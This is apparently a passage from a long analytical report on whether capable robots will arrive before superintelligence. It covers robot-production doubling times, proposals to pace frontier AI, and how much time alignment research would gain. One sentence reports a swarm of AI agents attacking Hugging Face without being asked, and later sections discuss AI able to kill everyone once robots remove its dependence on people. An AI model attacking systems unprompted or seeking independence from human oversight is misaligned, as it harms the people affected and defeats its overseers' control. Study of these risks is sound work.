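Forethought's argument makes it likely that W_R is greater than zero. The lead is negative only if W_S is shorter than W_R.

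Some forecasters expect W_S to be very short. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supposed that AI would match the best human programmers in March 2027, and estimated that superintelligence would follow in April 2028. It estimated that the last stage, from AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to superintelligence, would take humans 95 years. With AI making research 250 times faster, that work would take less than five months. If the speed-up were only 25-fold, it would take nearly four years, and capable robots could well arrive in the meantime. The forecast relies heavily on intuition, and its 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the model.

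That forecast assumes no increase in the computing power used for training, so all the progress comes from better software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are severe, AI spends decades getting a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the extra chips to get smarter again. Capable robots could then arrive long before superintelligence. The order Forethought predicts therefore depends a good deal on whether AI can improve itself quickly without waiting for new chips.

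### From directed workers to robot factories

In the first of Forethought's three stages, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let AI watch and advise them. AI could also use the recordings to redesign how whole factories run. This stage requires only cognitive progress, so it could begin while robots still work poorly. Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

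| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose desk jobs AI has taken move to manual work |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The estimate is rough and may count some gains twice, for example because a firm can be productive partly because it employs the best workers. Twice as many manual workers also might not produce twice as much, since they would need tools and machines. But even a fourfold gain would provide a great deal of extra labour for building the first robot factories.

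In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole system, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits the human body, but Forethought expects more specialised designs to replace them. The third stage is nanotechnology, which uses very small machines to build things because small objects are quicker to make.

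Capable robots would arrive some time before the end of the second stage. The lead would be negative only if superintelligence came before them, perhaps during the first stage. But the first stage doesn't require superintelligence, because AI about as good as an excellent factory manager could probably direct the workers.

### How fast robots could double

The number of factory robots worldwide most recently took six years to double. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly self-replicating robots could double in number with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour.

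The first method divides the capital of US manufacturing, meaning its buildings and machines, by the value that manufacturing adds in a year:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year = 2.1 years

Forethought prints both amounts in billions but must mean trillions, because manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of a US economy of nearly $30 trillion. The ratio is the same either way. At that ratio, factories would take about two years to produce as much capital as they now have, if all their earnings went into new capital.

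Doubling could take less time than that, because the first new machines can start work while others are still being built. If factories continuously reinvested their output, the doubling time would be ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, though replacing worn-out machines would lengthen it. A more serious problem is that the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on. An economy that copies itself would have to expand those too.

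The second method starts from a single robot. If it costs $100,000 and produces $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months. That output is worth about $27 for each hour of round-the-clock work, a plausible wage for an American manual worker. But the robot also needs a factory to work in. If each robot required another $140,000 of buildings and equipment, for example, the payback time would be one year.

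Payback time in dollars can differ from physical doubling time. Millions of robots would lower the price of manual labour, so each robot would earn less. Early on, buyers competing for scarce robots would push up their price. Both effects would lengthen the payback time even if factories could produce robots just as fast as before.

Forethought concludes that the first doublings would take about a year, although its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". It leans towards the shorter end partly because people would help at first and companies could convert existing factories. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

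Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, deals with the missing mines and power stations. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. He then looks for the fastest rate at which all of them could grow together if machines did all the work. A simplified version of the condition is

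x = Ax + (d + g)Kx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, A is the inputs needed per unit of output, and K is the capital needed per unit of output. A fraction d of the capital wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. Output has to cover the inputs that industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital needed for growth.

On this basis, Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. The result barely changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, since they are a small part of total output. The economy would double every 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of its output. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be no workers to staff many more factories.

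The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both assume that machines can do every necessary job. Binder thinks a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19 tasks. That seems too optimistic if the remaining tasks require rare skills or, as Lee argues, have to be done in thousands of remote places.

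Growth would also be slower at first, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce today. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves, based on the experience of other industries. The central figure, three doublings, comes from the whole economy. The next table starts from a million robots, about as many as manufacturers would have built by January 2030 in Denain and Rivière's scenario. It assumes the first doubling takes a year.

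| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Years to 100 million robots | Years to a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time never halves | 6.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since the last few doublings would each take less than a week. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks might be possible in principle, because fruit fly populations can double in days. But one reader of its article objects that a solar-powered factory could not double that fast, because of the energy it needs. Another reader suggests that superintelligence would need fewer doublings than human engineers to achieve the same savings. If it learned ten times as much from each robot built, it would reach a given cost about 3.3 doublings sooner, or a little over three years sooner at one doubling a year.

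### A robot economy under superintelligence

AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes an industrial explosion with superintelligence in charge from the start. In the version where the United States and China keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028 both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell human workers how to build the factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. The zones would double in size about every year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

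According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months of superintelligence turning to robotics. He thinks superintelligence would learn to control robots extremely quickly, and that producing enough of them would be the greater bottleneck. He expects companies to convert car factories and hire millions of people, including many who know nothing about construction, because AI could coach them.

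Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligence could convert factories about five times as fast as they were converted in the Second World War. They also compare a car factory's weight with its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space and would weigh about 600,000 tons if it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that a car factory produces its own weight in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year too.

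The comparison is weak evidence about how long that would take. A ton of concrete wall is much easier to produce than a ton of precision gears, and the calculation leaves out the factories that supply the plant with steel, batteries and many other parts. Binder's tables include these suppliers, so his estimate of one to two years is better supported.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière assume that manufacturers will be making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Starting from that rate, output would have to double about six times in one year to reach 12 million, whereas their scenario allows three years for somewhat less growth. The comparison isn't exact, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count all the new kinds of robot, many of which might need fewer of the scarce gears.

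Tesla expects to need a year and a half at Fremont to get from the last car to useful robots in quantity. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to less than four months. Superintelligence could shorten the time spent finding faults, designing tools and chasing suppliers, but new buildings and gear-cutting machines would still take time to make. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a claim that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt".

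The date of superintelligence in *AI 2027* was also earlier than its authors' median forecasts. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to prevent it. A later date wouldn't by itself lengthen the gap between superintelligence and robots, and it would give robot makers more time to prepare.

### Piloting the robots that already exist

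Inference Magazine objects that superintelligence could not "solve robotics" by thinking alone. A computer can test whether a new AI system does research better than the old one, but testing a better robot controller eventually requires a robot. Better robot bodies take even longer to develop. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding one project to replace gearboxes with magnets and another to develop clutches that could send power from one gearbox to several joints. Such inventions might relieve the shortage of reducers. AI could search through possible designs, but engineers would still have to make the parts and wear them out to see how long they last.

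Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this objection. They think superintelligence would still need real-world experiments, but substantially fewer than human experts need, because it would have excellent simulations and data from large fleets of robots. Suppose human experts need ten rounds of development to produce a new robot hand, and each round takes a month of building and a month of testing, for a total of 20 months. If superintelligence needed only three rounds, the hand would be ready in six months. Testing many designs at once could further reduce the number of rounds, but it would not shorten each round.

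A reader's comment on the Inference Magazine article argues that new robot hardware would be unnecessary. The commenter reasons that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely in hours, so an AI from a true intelligence explosion should learn at least as fast. It could then steer existing robots directly, without a specially trained controller for each task. The commenter admits to not being an expert, and recalls a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot cleaning a messy house.

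Binder offers stronger evidence that existing hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. These examples suggest a skilled controller can make up for a crude hand.

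The examples of remote manipulators and amputees with hooks don't show that today's robots could do most manual work. Binder points out that remote manipulators were worth using only where a person couldn't be present, so people may have tolerated slow, expensive machines. An amputee with a hook still has a human shoulder, back and sense of balance. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee's worry about elbow motors wearing out within a week applies however skilled the pilot is.

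Experimenters could test much of this without advanced AI. They could have skilled operators attempt several hundred randomly chosen ordinary manual jobs through the best existing robots, and record the share of jobs completed, the time taken and the number of breakdowns. If the operators completed most of the jobs at a reasonable speed and the robots kept working for months, the teleoperation argument would be very strong. If the operators failed at most of the jobs, the hardware objection would be right and better control would not be enough.

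### The sign of the lead and the length of the gap

If remote-controlled robots can already do most manual work, superintelligence cannot come much before capable robots. People already do the cognitive work of operating these robots, so superintelligence should be able to do it too. If robots weren't already capable, they would become so as soon as someone connected them to superintelligence. At worst, a working prototype would arrive at about the same time as superintelligence.

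Capable robots could easily arrive before superintelligence, because controlling a robot as well as a person can requires much less than superintelligence. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and he explicitly assumes that AI does not improve itself to superintelligence. If he is right, capable robots would arrive with AGI, and their lead would be about as long as the time from AGI to superintelligence. That might be months in a scenario like *AI 2027*, or years if AI progress depends on building more chip factories.

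If capable robots have to wait for better hardware, superintelligence would probably come first if the intelligence explosion is fast. The gap before capable robots would then depend mainly on how many physical experiments are left. With the short development cycles in the hand example, it might be six months to two years. A second commenter on the Inference Magazine article expects a "substantial delay" because people would first have to do the research and build the factories and power plants. Lee would expect the delay to last decades if repair and durability need a new kind of technology.

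The growth arguments are more persuasive for robots at scale. Even with superintelligence directing production, factories would take years to make hundreds of millions of robots. If output were a million a month one year after superintelligence, as in *AI 2027*, and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million just under four years after superintelligence. Faster cost reductions could shorten this to perhaps two or three years, while a slow start or a shortage of machine tools would lengthen it. Robots at scale would come first only if the intelligence explosion took several years longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, or if governments delayed it.

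*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year under the plan, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

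## Conditions under which robots would come first

Capable robots would almost certainly arrive first if superintelligence were held back until 2040, as the AI Futures Project recommends. They could also arrive first without a deliberate delay, if manual work needs little general intelligence or if progress in cognitive AI slows on its own. In every case, the length of their lead would depend partly on how much the robots sped up the development of superintelligence.

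### Manual skill without general intelligence

Animals show that dexterity doesn't require abstract reasoning. A monkey can climb trees and peel fruit, but it can't read a wiring diagram. If engineers could give a machine similar dexterity and just enough understanding to follow instructions, capable robots could arrive before superintelligence.

The simplest way to automate manual work is to build a different machine for each job. Factories using the specialised robots that Lee expects might need few workers. But no single machine could do most manual tasks, so none would count as a capable robot and the lead would not have begun.

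Cotra expects physical automation to repeat the history of cognitive automation. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess, using methods specific to each. Coding, conversation and essay writing came later and at about the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of examples. Machines likewise took over some manual tasks in the 1700s, the 1800s and the 1950s. Self-driving cars handle far more variety than factory robots, but they can only drive. She thinks limited cognition was the main obstacle for self-driving cars and is also the main obstacle for the general-purpose robots that would do the remaining manual tasks.

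Robot foundation models could in principle learn a wide range of movements without learning to reason well about anything else. The RoboColosseum tests only partly support this. Specialised models could do well after training on the exact task, so narrow skills don't require general intelligence. But on unfamiliar tasks, two of the three general AI systems did better than the specialised model, which favours Cotra's view. The general systems still failed at most tasks, so robots must also lack something they haven't yet gained from general intelligence.

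If Cotra is right, robots' lead over superintelligence can't be longer than the time between AI that understands enough to run a robot and superintelligence, minus the time engineers need to turn that AI into a working machine. If such AI arrived in 2029, the engineering took two years and superintelligence arrived in 2033, the lead would be two years. If robots need only good motor skills, there is no such limit. Robots that arrived in 2032, Holson's earliest date for home robots, would lead by 18 years if superintelligence took until 2050, though neither Cotra nor Lee forecasts a lead close to that long. Robotics companies are investing as if broad motor skills were within reach, but they can make money from robots that fold laundry without having such skills.

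### A slowdown in cognitive progress alone

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the main approach to AI will stall. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the world works, and that AI has to learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan.

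LeCun's argument is a poor reason to expect robots first, because robots need to understand the physical world at least as much as chatbots do. If language models stop improving because they lack that understanding, robots that use them will probably stop improving too.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow for economic reasons. Much of the recent progress has come from spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. Ord argues that returns diminish, so equal gains require ever larger increases in spending. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, similarly says in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that expanding capabilities takes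 exponentially growing amounts of money.

Robots are more likely to come first if Ord is right than if LeCun is. Robot developers are mainly short of data, so they could keep improving their models after frontier developers can no longer afford more computing power.

There was no sign of a slowdown in 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Quartz (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude contributes more than 80% of the company's code and engineers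 merge eight times as much code a day as they did two years earlier. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, so METR's finding is better evidence.

Ord's slowdown starts in 2027, so these figures don't rule it out. For it to happen, rising costs would have to outweigh AI's large and growing contribution.

A rough calculation shows how large the slowdown would have to be. Measured from October 2026, the Metaculus medians put superintelligence 39 months away and a house-building robot 70 months away. If cognitive progress runs at a fraction s of the expected speed and robotics at a fraction r, the lead in months is

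L = 39/s − 70/r

| Speed of cognitive progress | Speed of robotics | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as expected | As expected | −4.2 years |
| As expected | As expected | −2.6 years |
| Half | As expected | +0.7 years |
| One third | As expected | +3.9 years |
| Half | Three quarters | −1.3 years |
| Half | Half | −5.2 years |

If robotics advanced at its expected speed, cognitive progress would have to slow to about 56% of its expected speed for capable robots and superintelligence to arrive together. A slowdown that affected both equally would put robots even further behind. The more robots depend on general AI, the closer the outcome is likely to be to the last row.

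### Slowing frontier AI by agreement

Governments and companies could also slow cognitive AI deliberately. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of "automated AI development". On 12 September, Amodei published his own proposal. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

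Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. He proposed three steps short of a halt: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. One of his reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

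The pauses so far have lasted weeks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

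In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He instead proposed a law that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

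In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's year or two. Even that is an upper limit, because developers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

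Even Amodei's full two-year delay would not put robots first on the Metaculus dates. It would move superintelligence from January 2030 to January 2032, still seven months before robots could build a small house. Governments would have to enforce a much longer delay. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments have considerable leverage because frontier AI depends on huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain.

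Such an agreement faces several obstacles. A pact between competitors could break antitrust law, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, UA.News reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi interprets Amodei's objection to a pause as an objection to America stopping while China continues. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make that manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

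### Could robotics be exempt?

Most robotics companies might not need a special exemption. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. Regulators could block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. A model that folds laundry would presumably pose little danger in the areas the law would test, such as biology and cybersecurity. But UA.News notes that Amodei hasn't defined where the frontier begins, so it's unclear which start-ups would have to comply.

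OpenAI's response might leave robotics even freer. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. UA.News reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before moving up a level. OpenAI would measure intelligence partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A robot could become much more dexterous without improving that score. And if manual work requires no more than human-level intelligence, a limit set somewhat above that level would hold back superintelligence but not robots.

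Robots that depend on the newest frontier models would be harder to exempt from a delay in frontier AI development. A company that has adapted an older model can keep using it even if the next one is delayed. But if general AI systems become the best robot controllers, as the RoboColosseum results suggest they might, delaying the next frontier model would also delay the next robot controller.

The wording of the rules would matter too. Amodei's proposed waiting period would stop a new model from helping to build frontier models, so engineers could apparently still use it for robotics. Anthropic's 14-day rule is broader. The passage that Häggström quotes covers research on "the capabilities of future AI models", and a robot controller is an AI model. The difference matters little over 14 days, but it would matter if the wait grew to a year.

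An exemption could also become a loophole, since a company might train a powerful general model and register it as a robot controller. Regulators could close the loophole by judging models by their capabilities, but they would then also restrict any robot controller that needed frontier intelligence. Exempting robotics is therefore easiest if manual skill requires little general intelligence.

### Could robots bring superintelligence closer?

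Robots could hasten superintelligence by building chip factories, power stations and data centres. They might not help much with chip factories at first if Lee is right that the factories mainly lack unwritten expertise, such as how to fix a particular machine. They might help sooner with data centres and power lines, which involve more ordinary construction work.

More experiments could also speed up research. Forethought points out that some technologies might not progress faster until robots have built the physical infrastructure to run experiments. New chip designs, for example, have to be fabricated and tested.

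None of this would have much effect during a short lead, because Denain and Rivière's scenario implies too few robots in the first three years. Suppose superintelligence would arrive N years after capable robots if the robots had no effect on it. Suppose also that after d years there are enough robots to make AI progress k times as fast. If N is greater than d, the lead is

L = d + (N − d)/k

With d = 4 and k = 2, a ten-year lead shrinks to seven years, and a 20-year lead shrinks to 12. A three-year lead doesn't change, because superintelligence arrives before the robots can speed it up.

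Robotics research could have an effect much sooner, since other developers can copy a good idea without waiting for a factory. Robotics researchers work on continual learning, which lets a system keep learning after its initial training, and on world models, which predict what will happen after an action. Both could help an AI that has no body. Developers of robots and of language models also share many engineering problems, such as training on large amounts of video and detecting when a task is beyond a model's ability.

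If LeCun is right about what language models lack, world models good enough for robots could also remove the main obstacle to human-level AI. Superintelligence might then arrive fairly soon after robots. So far, though, the clearest transfer has gone the other way, with general AI systems learning to control robots.

Revenue from robots could also pay for AI research, especially at a company such as Google that develops both. The robots would have to be profitable, though, and Physical Intelligence had no revenue when it was discussing a $20 billion valuation.

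Robotics could instead delay superintelligence by competing with it for money, chips and engineers. The robotics industry is too small to do so now. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News, about 27 times what investors put into humanoids in all of 2025. A $500 billion programme to manufacture robots, which Metaculus forecasters consider more likely than not before 2031, might divert a noticeable share of these resources. But if robots succeed, investors could also put more money into AI of every kind.

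Public reaction is harder to predict. Gloor (2024), in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, admits that he didn't foresee how much ChatGPT would raise awareness of AI risk and make it easier to propose new policies. He argues more broadly that forecasters often predict a technology without considering how people will respond to it. Capable robots on building sites and in shops would be at least as hard to ignore as a chatbot. If voters then demanded limits on frontier AI, superintelligence would come later and the robots' lead would grow. But voters might instead demand limits on robots to protect jobs, in which case companies might deploy fewer of them while AI research continued as before.

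### Robots before AI that can kill everyone

A comment under Gloor's LessWrong post of 10 May 2024, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, claims that "in most worlds" robotics will reach a human level before AI can kill everyone. A later reply in the thread contrasts the replier's view with that of "habryka", the username of Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, so he probably wrote the comment.

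The claim is about when AI could kill everyone, not when superintelligence arrives. The commenter thinks AI might be able to kill more than 90% of people without advanced robots, but probably couldn't kill more than 99% until robotics is thoroughly solved. On that reasoning, robots come first largely because the chosen endpoint requires them. An AI in a data centre could be far better than the best humans at all cognitive work and still be unable to kill everyone. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, capable robots in 2032 and AI able to kill everyone in 2033, the claim would be correct even though robots came two years after superintelligence.

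Another commenter in the same thread appears to expect the opposite order, with at least a few years between the first AI slightly smarter than humans and the mass production of highly dexterous robots. This forecast also leaves open whether capable robots would arrive before superintelligence, because AI slightly smarter than humans would come before superintelligence, and the first capable robots would come before mass production. Both commenters could therefore be right whichever arrives first.

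The leads in the table use the Metaculus dates where the calculation needs a starting point.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill needs little general intelligence | Robots do well at tasks they have trained on | They usually fail at unfamiliar tasks, and general AI systems often do better | Up to 18 years with robots in 2032 and superintelligence in 2050; perhaps two years if Cotra is right |
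| Cognitive progress slows but robotics doesn't | Ord's argument about rising costs; LeCun's doubts about language models | AI progress sped up in 2026 | +0.7 years at half speed; +3.9 years at one third |
| An agreement slows frontier AI but not robotics | The biggest companies endorse a slower pace; Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies | Pauses have lasted weeks; the best robots may need frontier models | −0.6 years after a two-year delay; more than +7 years if superintelligence waits until 2040 |
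| Robots don't greatly hasten superintelligence | Too few robots in the first years to affect chip or power supply | Research can transfer quickly; revenue could fund AI | Creates no lead, but prevents a cut such as ten years to seven |

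## What alignment research would gain and what early robots would cost

Capable robots that arrived two or even ten years before superintelligence would help alignment research only if they delayed superintelligence or made the research more productive. The gain would also depend on what work remains, because extra staff can speed up some kinds of work but not others. A large enough robot workforce would also remove a protection people have now. AI systems currently rely on people to mine, build and repair what they run on, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

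### Work that takes calendar time

More researchers, or AI systems that can stand in for them, could speed up much of alignment research, such as writing code, running short experiments and trying variations on a training method. But an experiment on whether an AI stays honest through a year of continuous work takes a year, however many people are available. Laws, inspection agencies and agreements between governments also take time, because people have to negotiate them and then learn to work with them. Ordinary AI research has such delays too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

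Theory is harder to classify. Ten times as many mathematicians might not find a missing idea ten times as fast. But Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, because AI systems can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. He has co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to work this way.

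Suppose part of a project takes C years regardless of staffing, and the rest would take W years with today's staff. If the two parts have to follow one another, m times as much labour finishes the project in

T = C + W/m

With C = 2 and W = 10, the project takes 12 years with today's labour, three years with ten times as much and 2.1 years with a hundred times as much. Increases beyond the first tenfold save less than a year in total. If superintelligence were two years away, no amount of labour would finish the project in time, but a one-year delay would be enough with ten times today's labour.

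In each hypothetical case below, robots arrive at the start of 2034 and superintelligence at the start of 2036, a lead of two years. The gains are in years of progress at today's rate. "Labour" is the amount available for alignment research. It is the same with or without early robots, except in the fourth row, where the robots' arrival doubles it.

| Effect of early robots | Superintelligence without them | Labour | Gain in calendar-bound work | Gain in work that labour speeds up |
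|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Start of 2036 | Today's | 0 | 0 |
| Governments delay superintelligence by a year | Start of 2035 | Today's | +1 | +1 |
| Governments delay superintelligence by a year | Start of 2035 | Five times today's | +1 | +5 |
| Funders double alignment staff from 2034 | Start of 2036 | Twice today's | 0 | +2 |
| Superintelligence comes six months sooner | Mid-2036 | Five times today's | −0.5 | −2.5 |

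The last row shows that abundant AI labour makes each month gained or lost matter more. When alignment research runs five times as fast, losing six months means losing two and a half years of progress at the original pace.

A delay also means more months with AI systems that are already dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, separates two kinds of risk. State risk builds up each month that a model is in use, since people may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a more capable model, and is the same whether developers take that step quickly or slowly. Slower development adds to state risk but gives researchers more time to learn before each step.

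Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast researchers learn. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model, in which safety knowledge after t months is S = σt, where σ is the rate of learning, and danger is proportional to e^(−S). If σ were 0.05 a month, taking a risky step six months later would cut its risk by 26%, because e^(−0.3) is 0.74. If σ were zero, the six months would only add exposure. In the paper's calibration, the value of an extra month rises and then falls as σ grows, presumably because very fast learning removes most of the danger without the extra month.

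Computing power can also substitute for time. In Gan's main scenario, an AI developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. It takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in the period, cuts that chance to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. For the same loss, the best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

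If this scenario is roughly right, a company could get most of the benefit without waiting for robots or anything else to slow it down. But the model is based on the assumption that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it does.

### How much time alignment needs

In June 2026, Irving said he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029, though he allowed that it could take 10 to 20. If his main estimate and the Metaculus date of August 2032 are both right, robots able to build a small house would arrive three or four years after superintelligence.

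According to Irving, the leading companies have broadly similar alignment plans. They train models to have good character, use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, and watch for signs of bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that fall short of people in important respects, and people can usually tell whether such models have done good work. Beyond that level, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

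Irving also thinks extra time could help even without new discoveries. During a pause of a few months, a company could use a safer training method that is two to ten times slower, which competition might otherwise rule out.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that once AI has automated AI research, companies should redirect as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to alignment and other protective work. The plan needs a period of at least six to twelve months in which AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but can still be controlled. It would fail if AI went from useful to superintelligent within weeks, or if the first automated researchers were very good at improving AI but poor at everything else.

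Cotra expects that, by default, about 12 months will pass between automated AI research and vastly superhuman AI, which she considers too short. She would prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years, with capabilities rising slowly throughout. She favors this over a long pause because capabilities might jump when the pause ended.

Her greatest worry is that companies won't redirect enough labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might assign only 100 to it. If the company assigned 10% instead, it would have 10,000 working on safety, a hundredfold increase. Stretching one year into ten would multiply the time by only ten, though it would help with work that more labour can't speed up.

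Cotra's period starts when AI automates AI research, so it can be much shorter than the robots' lead over superintelligence. If robots arrived in 2034, AI automated AI research in 2040 and superintelligence followed in 2041, the robots' lead would be seven years but Cotra's period would last only one. The first six years could still be useful for theory, regulation and long experiments, but researchers would not yet have the AI labour that Cotra's plan depends on.

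More years of research might not be enough to solve alignment. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that humanity could probably solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but that without retries, even three hundred years would very likely end in the wrong answer. The page compares this with astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. In alignment, the observation that refutes a popular theory might be a superintelligence killing everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the theory.

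Cotra disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether experience with weaker AI can substitute for retries. If methods that work on one generation usually need only small changes for the next, then each generation is a fairly safe trial, and extra years allow more trials. But if superintelligence behaves in ways that weaker systems never do, researchers could spend decades becoming more confident in a method that will fail. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the two-year delay that Amodei wants would do little for alignment itself.

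### What automated researchers have done so far

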